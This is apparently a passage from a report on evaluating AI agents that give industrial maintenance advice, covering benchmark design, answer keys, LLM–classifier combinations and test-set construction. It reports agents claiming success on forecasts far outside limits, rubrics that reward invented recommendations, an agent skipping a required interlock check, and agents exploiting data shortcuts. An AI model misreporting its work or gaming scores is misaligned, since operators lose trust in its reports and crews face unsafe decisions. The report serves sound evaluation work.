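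In part of the test, the agent can recover the hidden facts by querying an audit tool. To score on the main recovery measure, it must query the tool, then avoid the action in the forbidden version and finish the job in the permitted one, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero. Access to the tool reduced unsafe actions for all ten models, but some used it inconsistently, and having the facts did not guarantee the right action. For the turbine, an assessor could hide the manufacturer's temperature limit. A good agent would look for the limit or say that it cannot support continued running without it.

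The answer key needs a verdict for cases where there isn't enough data to judge safety. *ElecSafety* (2026), which tests advice about microcontroller boards, uses three verdicts: safe, hazardous and cannot determine. If a test offers only the first two, an agent can gain marks for a lucky guess and lose them for correctly asking for more data.

Sometimes an agent doesn't read evidence that is available to it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent that had an approved request to disable a faulty air-quality sensor in a house. The agent read the sensor's record and the request, disabled the sensor and updated the maintenance record. It did not consult the required source on interlocks, which are safeguards that block an action until certain conditions hold. The tools reported success at each step, so an assessor who looked only at the outcome would have passed the agent. Only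 the log of tool calls showed the missing step.

Outdated evidence is harder to spot because it looks like good evidence. *Why Your Lockout Procedures Stop Matching Reality Within 12 Months* (Nugent, 2026) describes a plant whose isolation procedures are accurate on the first day but out of date within months, after staff replace a motor, move a guard and reroute an air line. To test for this, an assessor can put both the old and new procedures in the document collection and check that the agent uses the new one. The assessor can also include only the old procedure and a later work order for the new motor, and check that the agent reports the conflict.

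An agent invents support when it makes a claim with no record behind it, or cites a record that does not contain what it claims. An assessor can trace each cited reading, work order and manual page to its source. The assessor can also delete a record the agent relied on and run the case again. If the agent still cites the deleted record, it did not get the claim from the evidence.

Grading rules can encourage a model to invent recommendations. Under the rubric that O'Donncha and colleagues used for the Condition Insight Agent, the agent should create an item only when facts about the asset support it. But the rubric gives full marks for completeness only to exactly seven recommendations, and the lowest mark to fewer than three. If a machine had only two problems, an agent that reported just those two would get the lowest mark for completeness, and an agent tuned to that score would learn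 to add unsupported recommendations. A better rubric would give full marks for listing every supported action and deduct marks for anything extra.

### Do models evaluate an alarm or recognise it?

The *DiagnosticIQ* benchmark applied the same method to a large set of equipment alarms, changing one fact that should change the answer. It starts from 118 rules that a team of ten experts developed over seven years for equipment in buildings. Each rule joins sensor conditions with "and" or "or", usually states how long they must last, and comes with a list of likely causes or checks. Nearly half the rules concern air handling units, and the rest cover 15 other kinds of equipment, such as chillers, boilers and pumps.

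Software split each rule into the combinations of conditions that could trigger it and turned these into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. In about three-quarters of them, the model has to pick the option that best fits the conditions, and the wrong options come from other rules. In the rest, it has to pick the option that does not belong. That option comes from another rule, and the others are causes or checks from the original rule.

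The researchers tested 29 models without tools or examples. The main score averages the results for the 16 kinds of equipment, so that air handling units do not dominate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 73.6%, then GPT-5.4 at 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72.7%. These gaps are too small to rank the three, since so many questions come from the same few rules. All three developers have released newer models since.

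When the researchers raised the number of options from four to ten, the leading model's score fell to 59.8%, and only five of the 29 models stayed above 50%. A simple program that chose the option whose wording was closest to the question scored 38.9%, higher than 14 of the models.

Part of the fall is simple arithmetic, because a guess is right less often when there are more options. If a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among k options for the rest, then:

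share known = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For the leading model, this gives about 65% with four options and 55% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses would explain roughly four points of the 14-point drop. The estimate is rough because some questions in the original set did not have four options. The extra options also came from similar rules, so a few may have been reasonable answers.

One chiller rule illustrates the **inversion test**. The rule applies when a chiller has been off for three hours but has drawn more than 5 kW throughout. The options are excessive cooling, an oil heater, clogged filters and excess equipment left on. The oil heater is correct because it keeps the lubricant warm while the machine is idle and would account for the power.

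The inverted version reverses the comparison, so the idle chiller draws less than 5 kW and there is no longer anything to explain. The test adds the option "None of the above", which becomes the only correct answer. A model that evaluates the condition should switch to this option, but one that has only learned to associate idle chillers with oil heaters will not.

Claude Opus 4.6 kept the old answer 63% of the time and chose "None of the above" 21% of the time. Two Mistral models kept the old answer about half the time. The researchers later extended the test to eight models, and none chose the correct option on more than 24% of the questions.

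This is strong evidence that models often match an alarm to a familiar pattern, but the exact figure should be treated with some caution. A small oil heater could draw less than 5 kW, so the old answer is not absurd in this example, and models may avoid "None of the above" for reasons unrelated to the alarm. A useful control would be to add that option to the original questions and count how often models wrongly choose it. Even so, a plant should worry about an agent that gives the same advice after a reading crosses a limit.

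The researchers also reordered and relabelled the options and reworded the prompts, and no model answered both the original and altered versions correctly more than 51.5% of the time. Each extra calculation or comparison in a rule cut the leading model's odds of a correct answer by about 47%. This suggests letting ordinary software do the comparison and pass the result to the model.

These multiple-choice questions test recognition. A model that picks "broken belt" from a list might not suggest it unprompted or tell the technician to isolate the fan. Every wrong answer also counts the same, whether following it would waste ten minutes or destroy a compressor. Many of the options are causes, such as the oil heater, so a correct answer may not specify what to do.

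The score also does not measure the quality of the reasoning. For a pump alarm, Mistral Large chose faulty pressure sensors and explained that the motor was under a stable load. An expert gave the explanation 2 out of 10, because the rule is meant to detect a motor drive that isn't changing speed when it should. A technician who followed the model's reasoning would have no reason to check the drive.

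The answer key may be open to dispute. Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions and averaged 45%, with a best score of 67.5%. All nine missed the same 12 questions, although the people who wrote the rules had rated all 12 as entry-level. The researchers conclude that the test needs specialist knowledge. Some answers may also reflect how the rule writers phrase things, since one of the correct options was "Larger AHU problem". A panel of certified specialists could settle this, but the study did not include one.

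The benchmark may also underrate an agent in actual use, which could look up the equipment's manual or run a calculation. *DiagnosticIQ* is therefore most useful as a source of test designs. A plant can invert its own alarm rules in an afternoon, and if an agent fails that test, the plant doesn't need to try it further on those alarms until someone has fixed it.

### When a language model sits above a specialist model

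Many agents weigh a specialist model's diagnosis against other evidence. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) found that these agents often do worse than the specialist model alone.

The main experiment used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to test fault diagnosis. Kim used 150 simulated runs, 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. The specialist was a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, that Kim trained on 300 other runs. The seven language models were Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

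Each model diagnosed each run three times:

1. **Unaided:** the model reads a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and chooses one of the six conditions.
2. **Repeat:** it receives exactly the same prompt again.
3. **Advised:** it receives the same prompt plus one line with the specialist's diagnosis.

The repeat call is needed because a language model may change its answer for no reason. If a model drops a correct diagnosis after bad advice, the advice may not be to blame. Kim therefore subtracts the ordinary instability:

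effect of advice = P(advised answer wrong | unaided answer right) − P(repeat answer wrong | unaided answer right)

If 20% of the correct answers became wrong after advice and 5% became wrong when the question was repeated without advice, the advice would account for 15 percentage points.

The models averaged 64.7% unaided and 77.4% when given the specialist's diagnosis, while the specialist alone scored 83.3%. The combination was 5.9 points worse than the specialist (95% interval: 0.7 to 12.0 points worse). Someone who compared the combination only with the unaided models would have reported a 12.8-point improvement and recommended it.

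The seven models and 150 runs give 1,050 diagnoses, grouped by which source was right on its own. The table combines Kim's counts with totals calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Right on its own | Diagnoses | Combination right | Combination wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |
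| All | 1,050 | 813 | 237 |

The 140 cases in the second row are missed corrections, in which the specialist was right and the language model kept its wrong answer. The 15 in the third row are harmful acceptances, in which the model dropped a correct answer after wrong advice. Compared with always following the specialist, the combination lost 149 correct diagnoses (9 + 140) and gained 87 (84 + 3), and the net loss of 62 out of 1,050 is the 5.9-point gap.

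Always choosing the right answer when either the specialist or the models had it would have scored 92.8%. Each source was right on some questions the other got wrong, but the models were poor at telling which answer was right.

The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction and matched the specialist's accuracy by itself. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. It finished one run ahead of the specialist, mostly by copying it. No model was good at both accepting corrections and resisting errors. Because the models differed so much, a plant cannot assume that a replacement will behave like the model it used before.

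**An instruction to arbitrate lowered accuracy.** Kim told the models that both sources were fallible, asked them to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported, and added, "Do not automatically defer to either source." Harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. When the prompt also reminded the models of their earlier diagnosis, harmful acceptances fell to zero, but missed corrections rose to 215, and accuracy fell to 72.2%.

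Kim does not establish the cause, but the counts suggest one. The specialist was right in 295 of the 394 cases (75%) where exactly one source was right. An instruction that makes a model more independent will therefore usually cause more errors than it prevents. The prompt also told the models to weigh the two opinions but gave them nothing that would help them do so, such as the specialist's record on each type of fault.

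The original wording may have made things worse by describing the specialist's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", leading models to discount it. Kim chose the specialist partly because it made enough errors to study, so the possible gain from combining the sources may be larger here than in a typical plant.

The gap also appeared when the specialist was a random forest, another common kind of classifier, with the combination scoring 5.7 points below the specialist alone. More reasoning effort raised the unaided accuracy of four models by 5.2 points, but raised their accuracy when combined with the specialist by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. On two collections of bearing data, one of 22 comparisons clearly favoured the combination, three clearly favoured the better single source, and 18 were inconclusive.

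### Needless work and false reassurance

Overall accuracy does not separate two errors that matter greatly in maintenance: reporting a fault in a healthy machine, which leads to needless work, and clearing a faulty one. Kim's specialist was the most accurate overall, but it reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, or 56%. The unaided models made this error in 4.6% of cases and the combination in 9.7%.

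This matters because only one in six of the test runs was normal, whereas most alerts in service are false. The accuracies on normal and faulty runs can be reweighted to show what would happen with a different mix:

| Share of cases that are normal | Specialist | Unaided model | Combination | Always answers "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (Kim's test) | 83% | 65% | 77% | 17% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 50% |
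| 95% | 46% | 94% | 90% | 95% |

When normal and faulty cases are equally common, the combination is more accurate than either of its parts. When 95% of cases are normal, the unaided model is more accurate than the combination, and a useless program that never reports a fault is the most accurate of all. These figures come from only 25 normal runs and don't predict performance in a real plant, but they show that the ranking depends on the mix of cases and that accuracy is a bad measure when faults are rare.

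Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Kim gave the models extra physical information about each bearing's vibration in the XJTU-SY dataset. Missed faults fell from 48.3% to 0.6%, but the share of healthy bearings in which the models reported faults rose from 26.1% to 87.5%. Overall accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 51.4%, so that figure alone would not have revealed either change.

A plant should count false alarms and missed faults separately, and look at what the agent advises in each case. A false alarm that leads to a second thermometer reading does little harm, but a crew that opens a healthy bearing may leave behind dirt, a damaged seal or a poorly tightened bolt. For test cases where the machine is healthy, the most useful figure is the share of recommendations that involve opening it.

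To detect false reassurance, the test set needs faults whose symptoms are still weak, because an agent that recognises only obvious failures will report machines with early faults as healthy. "Normal", "keep running" and silence should all count as missed faults. "Not enough data" should be counted separately because it is often the right answer, but an agent that gives it for every difficult machine is of little use.

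### Comparing the system with its best component

Kim's study supports the rule that anyone buying or assessing an agent should compare the whole system with its best component on the same cases.

gain from the agent = result of the whole system − best result of any component alone

The agent should be compared with its components, including the specialist model and the language model without it, and with the plant's present analysts or alarm rules, which the agent would replace or assist. The assessor should choose the measure and the mix of cases before seeing any results, because otherwise it is too easy to find a measure on which the agent does best, as the reweighted table shows. A sensible approach would be to set a maximum for missed faults and then compare the number of needless jobs.

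If the whole system does worse, the plant can show the specialist's diagnosis to the crew unchanged and still use the language model to find the manual, summarise the history and draft the work order. It can also write a fixed rule for disagreements. In Kim's test, 24 of the specialist's 25 errors were in the normal runs and one class of fault, so a rule might send only disputed cases of those two kinds to a person. The plant would need to test any such rule on new cases, because a rule drawn from a set of errors will nearly always look good on that same set.

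The comparison has to cover the action as well as the diagnosis. A specialist model usually does not write a repair plan, so the agent's plan has to beat the one that an analyst or a standard procedure would have produced from the same alarm.

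## What benchmark scores say about a real plant

Few plants have had enough failures to test an agent thoroughly on their own machines, so suppliers often offer a public benchmark score instead. The score measures how one agent did on one set of tasks, so plant staff have to judge how closely those tasks resemble their own and whether the scoring would have caught the mistakes that worry them.

### What counts as success

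PHMForge tests whether an agent can use diagnostic software. Its 99 scenarios draw on public data about eight classes of equipment. Of these scenarios, 39 concern machine health, 20 require an estimate of remaining useful life, 20 require identifying the type of fault, and 20 deal with safety, policy or cost. The agent has 39 tools for loading data, training and running specialist models, measuring errors and comparing maintenance costs.

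Li and Feng got the 80.8% mentioned earlier from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same program solved 64.6%. Anthropic has since released newer models. Opus got the 25% when it had to write its own code instead of using the domain tools. The 80.8% therefore measures how well the agent chooses good tools that somebody else built and uses them in the right order. If a plant has no such tools for a machine, the 25% is probably more relevant.

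Even with the tools, the best agent often did worse than conventional methods. Its forecasts for turbofan engines were wrong by 14.8 cycles on average, against 10.5 for the published baseline. It identified motor faults correctly 71.4% of the time, against 83.6% for the baseline. These baselines come from PHM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) describes PHM-Bench as a test of domain knowledge, algorithm generation and task optimisation. A high score would suggest that a model knows the field and can write diagnostic code, but it would be little evidence of how the model handles a live alarm.

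The questions in AssetOpsBench are closer to those an engineer asks every day. Patel and colleagues spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 questions about four chillers and two air handling units, backed by 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. GPT-4.1 scored highest, completing 65% of the tasks when a supervising agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last. When the models had to write the whole plan first, GPT-4.1 completed only 38% and no model exceeded 46%. The score therefore depends on how the steps are planned as well as on the model, and a supplier who quotes the 65% for GPT-4.1 should be using the same kind of supervising agent.

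GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its 65% is poor evidence about today's models. The benchmark has also changed. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, it now has 467 scenarios in six domains, and failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining sources or tracing how equipment is connected.

The average also hides poor results on work orders, the category that matters most for maintenance advice. Of two smaller models, Granite 3.3 8B completed 15 of the 20 tasks on sensor data but only 2 of the 36 on work orders, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 12 and 7. Plant staff who want help with work orders should ask for the score on those tasks.

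Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, NextUnit-Bench, has the agent build a specialist model. The agent receives data from some machines and has two hours to write a program that predicts faults, wear or remaining life. The researchers then run the program on machines, or in some cases operating conditions, that the agent has not seen. They used 24 public datasets, divided in 58 ways, and scored each program against a baseline:

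score = 100 × max(0, 1 − E / B)

Here E is the program's error and B is the baseline, the average error of two simple models not tuned to the task. A score of 50 means the agent halved the baseline error. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 43.0, so it cut the baseline error by roughly 43% on average.

The formula gives zero to every program worse than the baseline. Five of Astra's 58 runs (8.6%) produced such a program. When Chen and colleagues allowed scores to go as low as −100, Astra's average dropped to 33.8 and Kimi K3 moved into first place with 37.7. This second version is more useful for a plant because a forecast worse than a crude one could lead the crew to miss a failure.

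The researchers also had Astra implement 20 published methods on four of the datasets. Only 6 of the 30 implementations beat Astra's own design. Half of the comparisons come from one collection of bearing data, where the published methods won 1 of 15. They won 5 of 15 on the other three datasets, and the best published method beat Astra on two of those three. Astra also produced both the designs and the implementations they were compared with, and only another language model checked whether the implementations were faithful to the published methods. A plant with a good specialist model should test that model against an agent's version before replacing it.

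NextUnit-Bench tests only predictions, not maintenance advice. A program that predicts the turbine's bearing will last nine more days does not recommend whether to stop the turbine, reduce its load or wait until Sunday. The score could help a plant choose who or what builds the forecasting model its agent uses, but it is not evidence about the agent's recommendations.

### Checking the answer key

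Li and Feng scored the runs with the two Claude models by hand because their automated test program could not operate Claude Code. Hand scoring can be accurate, but outsiders cannot simply rerun it, and scoring five borderline scenarios leniently would raise the result by five points.

A bigger problem is that the agent has access to the answers. One PHMForge tool loads the true remaining lives or fault labels, and others compare the agent's predictions with them. In the scenarios, the agent must run this comparison before it reports. The agent evidently did not just copy the answers, since its forecasts had sizeable errors. But a plant has no tools like these, because nobody knows how long a bearing will last until it fails or a crew takes it out.

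In one of Li and Feng's experiments, apparent completion rose from 81.0% to 99.7% when agents no longer had to calculate their own errors. The false-positive rate was 31%, with agents reporting success on predictions whose errors were three to five times the limit. Li and Feng take this as a reason to require verification. In a plant, the agent usually has to report without knowing the outcome, so its statement that a forecast succeeded is weak evidence.

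Some of the reference answers are partly circular. Li and Feng acknowledge that those for remaining life and fault type come from the same algorithms that the agent can call. If the agent uses a formula that predicts a bearing will last three weeks, and the reference answer came from the same formula, the agent earns a mark for finding the right tool, even though the bearing might fail in three days.

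The paper compares its results with a threshold of about 85% accuracy for unsupervised operation. It attributes this figure to "industrial adoption studies" but cites none, so readers cannot check which tasks or errors the figure covers. The test is also too small to show whether the agent meets the threshold. Even if the 99 scenarios were a random sample of such tasks, 80 successes would be consistent with a true success rate between about 72% and 87%.

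No single accuracy threshold could suit every recommendation. An agent that is wrong 15% of the time might be acceptable for suggesting which pump to look at first. But if 15% of recommendations to keep the turbine running were dangerously wrong, instead of the 2% in the earlier illustration, the estimate would rise from one harmful failure a century to about one every 13 years.

AssetOpsBench grades answers with a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, which is also one of the models tested. Patel and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human experts more closely than GPT-4.1 did on a sample of 40 tasks. When they later let the agents ask each other for clarification, Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, one point above GPT-4.1. Allowing clarification may well have helped, but a one-point lead is not a reason to prefer Maverick when Maverick graded the answers.

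Scoring choices can also change which team wins. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a public contest that 149 teams entered. One part of the final score was meant to count for 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it counted for almost nothing. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and weighting, and 56% produced a different winner.

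### From one machine to another

In the earlier PHMForge comparison, the pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors. This suggests that scores may not transfer, but the exact size of the drop is doubtful. The benchmark lists only five motor scenarios, and no whole number of successes out of five, or out of 15 if each scenario ran three times, gives 42.7%. The paper does not report how many cases the figure is based on. A drop of some size is more credible, because the agent also classified motor faults less accurately than bearing faults on a separate measure (71.4% against 87.2%).

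The word "bearing" can refer to different kinds of parts. The main bearing datasets in PHMForge record rolling bearings, which contain balls or rollers and show faults as patterns in their vibration. The turbine in the running example has a journal bearing, and its alarm came from a rising temperature. An excellent score on rolling bearings would be weak evidence that the agent can advise on the turbine's journal bearing.

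Patel and colleagues found even larger differences when they tried AssetOpsBench on other equipment. Their agent completed only 4 of 15 scenarios (26.7%) about compressors on metro trains, but nearly all of 42 scenarios from a system in live industrial use. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. Such agents can work well in service, as the near-perfect result shows, but the compressor result shows why a plant should not assume they will do as well on its own machines.

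The contest tests more directly whether a public score predicts performance on new tasks. Every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. Teams could make up to 50 submissions on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar equipment.

In the planning track, 20 teams improved how the agent drew up its plan. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The teams' ranking partly carried over, but the average score fell from 54.0% in public scoring to 42.7% in hidden scoring. Some drop was likely even if the scenarios were equally hard, because a team's best result out of many attempts usually includes luck.

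In the execution track, 13 teams improved how the agent carried out a fixed plan, and the correlation was −0.13. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. Each of the 11 scenarios is worth about nine points, so the leader went from eight successes to only five, and the other two teams went from five to seven. With so few scenarios, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 15 points from chance alone.

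*Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to +0.45 for the execution correlation and treats the result as only suggestive, which seems right. The contest shows that a place on an 11-task leaderboard is a bad reason to buy an agent, but it does not prove that public scores are worthless.

The same paper proposes ranking agents by how stable their order is under three kinds of change: scenarios kept back from the original test, a class of equipment left out of it, and reworded versions of the same question. A plant could use all three, for example by renaming "Chiller 6" as "Unit-CHX-06" and checking that the advice stays the same. But these tests still compare one benchmark result with another. The paper states that it has no data linking benchmark rankings to how often operators overrule an agent, how many false alarms it raises or how many incidents it prevents.

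NextUnit-Bench shows a related problem with averages. When Chen and colleagues repeated complete runs, no agent's average moved by more than 1.2 points, but two runs of the same agent on a single dataset could differ by more than 30. A plant with one kind of machine is like a single dataset, so it should test the particular forecasting program it intends to use, and test again if it asks the agent to build a new one.

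### Recordings that make prediction look easy

Public datasets often contain deliberately made faults. The bearing data from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), for example, record artificial damage to a handful of bearings. A deliberate cut tends to give a clear signal from the start, whereas the signal from natural damage starts faint and grows. A model can therefore score very well on artificial damage and still miss the early faults that a maintenance crew most wants to know about.

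Other datasets come from simulators. PHMForge takes 14 of its scenarios from C-MAPSS, a simulation of turbofan engines wearing out. Simulation gives researchers many histories that run from healthy to failed, which real plants rarely have because they repair machines before they fail. The simulated engines wear as they were programmed to, so the data may lack the misfitted parts, replaced sensors and undocumented repairs of a real engine's history.

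A fault can also look easy to recognise because of **data leakage**, in which information from the test reaches the model during training. Researchers usually cut a long vibration recording into short segments. If they divide the segments at random, the training and test sets canMore contain pieces of the same recording. The model can then succeed by recognising the bearing, its mounting or the background noise rather than the fault. Chen and colleagues note that this has inflated published accuracy on CWRU. Agents make a similar mistake. Li and Feng list mixing of training and test data as the main error in their best agent's turbofan forecasts.

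The remedy is to split the data by physical machine, so that all recordings from one bearing go into either the training set or the test set. NextUnit-Bench does this wherever the dataset contains separate machines. Methods with published accuracies of 99.7–99.9% on bearing data from Paderborn reached only 58–67% when Chen and colleagues held out a whole bearing for each condition. All of them misclassified the held-out bearing's inner-race fault as an outer-race fault. The researchers could not obtain the original splits, so it is unclear whether leakage, an easier choice of test bearing or something else explains the gap.

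Papers that test remaining-life predictions on C-MAPSS usually cap the true remaining life of the test engines at 125 cycles. If an engine has 200 cycles left and the model predicts 125, the capped error is zero and the real error is 75 cycles. The cap is defensible because an engine in good condition may show no sign of how long it will last, and nobody needs to schedule a repair that far ahead. But planners who treat the capped error as the ordinary forecasting error will leave too small a safety margin.

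The cap is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues rebuilt four published methods to predict the true remaining life. On engines within 125 cycles of failure, where capping changes nothing, the rebuilt methods were still wrong by 25 to 34 cycles. A crew would be planning the repair during those last 125 cycles.

Holding out whole machines for testing does not remove every shortcut. In one dataset on air handling units, the experimenters introduced faults in all the units on the same schedule, so the time of a reading was enough to predict the fault. Most of the strongest agents used this pattern. Testing on held-out units could not reveal the problem because they shared the schedule. Chen and colleagues exposed it by shifting each unit's timestamps by a random amount.

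The table compares results under the usual test and a stricter one.

| Data | Usual test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| C-MAPSS engines | Error of 13.7–18.7 cycles for three of four methods, with remaining life capped | Error of 31–37 cycles for all four, with true remaining life |
| Paderborn bearings | 99.7–99.9% accuracy, as published | 58–67% with whole bearings held out |
| Air handling units | Scores of up to 86, with the original clock times | About 18 or less, with shifted clocks |

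The same shortcuts can arise in a plant's own data. If technicians take extra vibration readings only when they already suspect a fault, a model may learn to predict faults from the fact that extra readings were taken. It would look accurate on past records but could not warn technicians of a fault before they suspected one.

### What the tests leave out

Benchmark records are cleaner than a plant's own, which may have a vague work order and no confirmed cause. PHMForge uses 18 of 52 candidate datasets, chosen because they were widely used, had explicit answers and suited the tasks, plus one on batteries. This selection makes scoring possible, but it favours machines that researchers have already studied and labelled. Patel and colleagues examined 135 public industrial datasets and found that only 39% mention failure modes, usually just one or two.

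Finding the right data is also part of the job. In PHMForge, the best agent completed 74.6% of the tasks when the question came with the data and 53.3% when it had to find and load the data itself. A supplier's demonstration that starts with the correct file open therefore leaves out some of the hardest work. The agent also did better on battery tasks when the question used exact identifiers such as "B0005" (91.7%) than when it used an operator's phrase such as "Battery 5" (80.6%).

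The developers also made sure that every scenario could be solved with the tools provided. A human expert ran each one before release, and the team revised or rejected those that exposed a gap in the tools. That is sensible for a test of tool use, but it means the agent never has to conclude that none of its tools is suitable. With the turbine, that might be the most important conclusion. An agent should not use a forecasting tool for rolling bearings on a journal bearing just because it has no other.

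Practical constraints are mostly missing too. The PHMForge tool that schedules maintenance takes an estimate of remaining life, the cost of preventive work, the cost of failure and a safety margin. It has no input for spare parts, access to the machine or production commitments.

Suppose the turbine's bearing has three weeks left. A plan to replace it in two weeks could fully satisfy the benchmark, but the plant can't carry it out if the new bearing takes eight weeks to arrive. The useful advice might be to stop the turbine and repair the old bearing, or to ask the manufacturer whether a lower load would make it last. The right choice could also change if the crane is on another job or the local grid needs the turbine's output this month. An assessor can extend the earlier same-fault tests to cover these constraints, changing one at a time.

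### How many independent cases there are

A large number of questions can make a benchmark look more precise than it is. *DiagnosticIQ* has 5,180 questions about the best explanation for an alarm, but they all come from 118 rules, or about 44 questions per rule. Two questions from the same rule may differ only in their wrong options. A model that gets one right will often get the other right too, so the second question adds little information.

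Statisticians correct for this with the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = N / design effect

Here N is the total number of questions, m is the average number of questions per rule, and ρ is the correlation between answers to questions from the same rule. Each question counts as a separate observation if ρ is 0, while all the questions from one rule count as a single observation if ρ is 1.

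The paper reports a correlation of 0.896. The design effect is therefore 1 + 43 × 0.896, or about 39.5, so the 5,180 observations are equivalent to about 130 independent ones (5,180 / 39.5). For a model with 75% accuracy, this increases the margin of error from about ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5.

This correction is probably too severe. The paper also calculates margins of error directly from each model's score on each rule. These average 4.14 points, compared with 1.28 when every question is treated as independent. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample of about 500. The two results most likely differ because the formula needs the correlation between single answers, while 0.896 measures the reliability of a rule's average score. The reported standard deviation between rules, 0.222, supports this explanation. For a model that is right 60%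 of the time, it implies a correlation of about 0.222² / (0.6 × 0.4), or 0.2, which also gives an effective sample of roughly 500.

Whichever figure is right, it supports the earlier warning against ranking the leading models. Comparing the top two models by rule gives a p-value of 0.51, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about half the time even if the models were equally good. This evidence does not justify paying more for the model in first place.

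Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each dataset as one unit when they estimate uncertainty. Astra's score of 43.0 then has a 95% interval of 32.4 to 53.8, which is wide but realistic for 24 datasets.

The same calculation applies to a plant's own test set. Suppose an engineer takes 1,000 hourly records from five bearing failures, 200 from each, and the correlation within a failure is 0.9. The design effect is about 180, so the records are equivalent to about six independent observations. Adding more hours from the same failures would hardly help, but adding records from a sixth failure would. With only five failures, the plant can still look for serious mistakes, but it cannot estimate a failure rate of a few per cent.

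### Questions to ask of any score

Plant staff can put these questions to a supplier before spending time on tests of their own:

1. What did the agent have to produce: a prediction, a choice from a list, an answer from records or a maintenance action?
2. Which model, tools and instructions produced the score, and are they the ones on sale?
3. How did the best specialist model or the existing procedure do on the same cases?
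4. Where did the reference answers come from, and could the agent see them or call the algorithm that produced them?
5. Who or what marked the answers, and did anyone check a sample independently?
6. Did the test use machines that were absent from the training data, and were any of them the same type as ours?
7. Were the faults natural, artificial or simulated, and did the researchers cap or alter the labels?
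8. How many separate machines, failures or rules do the cases come from, and how wide is the margin of error at that level?
9. What were the worst results, and did the scoring count them in full or turn them into zeros?
10. Did the right answer ever depend on spare parts, access or production, and could the agent earn credit for saying that it lacked a suitable tool or enough data?

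## Grading recommendations on past cases

A plant's closed cases come from its own machines and records, so there is less doubt than with a public benchmark about whether the results apply to that plant. But the files of a closed case also contain the answer, and an agent that searches them will find it unless the assessor removes it first.

### Building the test set

For each case, the assessor picks a decision time, such as the moment the alert reached the analyst, and reconstructs what was known then. For the turbine's hot bearing, the agent would get the temperatures up to the alert, the manuals in force and the earlier work orders, but not the repair order or the later reading of 97 °C.

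Filtering records by date alone can let in information that was added later. A work order opened on Monday may contain a cause code that the crew added on Friday, so the assessor should check the edit history or blank those fields. The original alert and raw readings are better than a summary written after the repair, because an analyst who knows that the bearing was misaligned will tend to mention the readings that point to misalignment and leave out the others.

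If every case in the set is a confirmed fault, an agent that always recommends a repair will look excellent. The assessor therefore has to add false alarms from the alarm log, breakdowns that happened without a prior alert, and cases where the crew rightly waited for a planned outage.

Faults will still make up a larger share of the test cases than of real alerts, because a random sample of alerts would contain very few. The assessor can correct for this by recording how many alerts each case represents. Suppose the plant keeps all 40 confirmed faults from recent years but only 60 of 1,200 false alarms. Each false alarm then counts 20 times, so an agent that recommends opening the machine in 6 of the 60 would have caused about 120 needless openings.

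The outcome of a past case shows whether the diagnosis was correct, but not whether the decision was right. A bearing may have lasted two more weeks by luck, even if leaving it in service was a bad decision. Two experts who did not work on the case should therefore write down the acceptable actions, using only the data available at the time of the decision, before they learn what happened.

Engineers will use some cases to adjust the agent's instructions, documents and thresholds. All the cases from one machine should go into either this development set or the test set, as with the public bearing data. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, kept a trained model fixed and changed only the bearings they tested it on. The model did worse on bearings it had not been trained on. Because its training was the same in both tests,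 the drop did not come from having fewer bearings to learn from.

The agent may read a test machine's history from before the decision time, since it will also have that history when deployed, but the engineers who tune the agent should not see it.

### Three studies of graded advice

The published work closest to this method is a series of three studies led by Sarah Lukens of the US consulting firm LMI. The models they tested are long out of date, so the studies' methods matter more than their scores.

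In the 2023 trial, Lukens and Ali gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard both the analysts' exam and a 76-question general maintenance exam. On the general exam, ChatGPT scored 72% and Bard 64%, against an assumed pass mark of 60%. On the analysts' exam, ChatGPT scored 67% and Bard 56%. When asked about the bleed system of a combustion turbine, which draws air from the machine, Bard instead explained the bleed margin on a printed page.

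Graders marked whether each answer was right and whether its explanation contradicted itself, was physically sound or contained invented claims. For recommendations, they also marked whether a person could follow the instructions and whether there was a safety problem. Four specialists, each with at least 25 years' experience, graded the analysts' exam. Grading took so much work that nobody asked a chatbot the same question several times, so the scores do not measure how much the answers vary.

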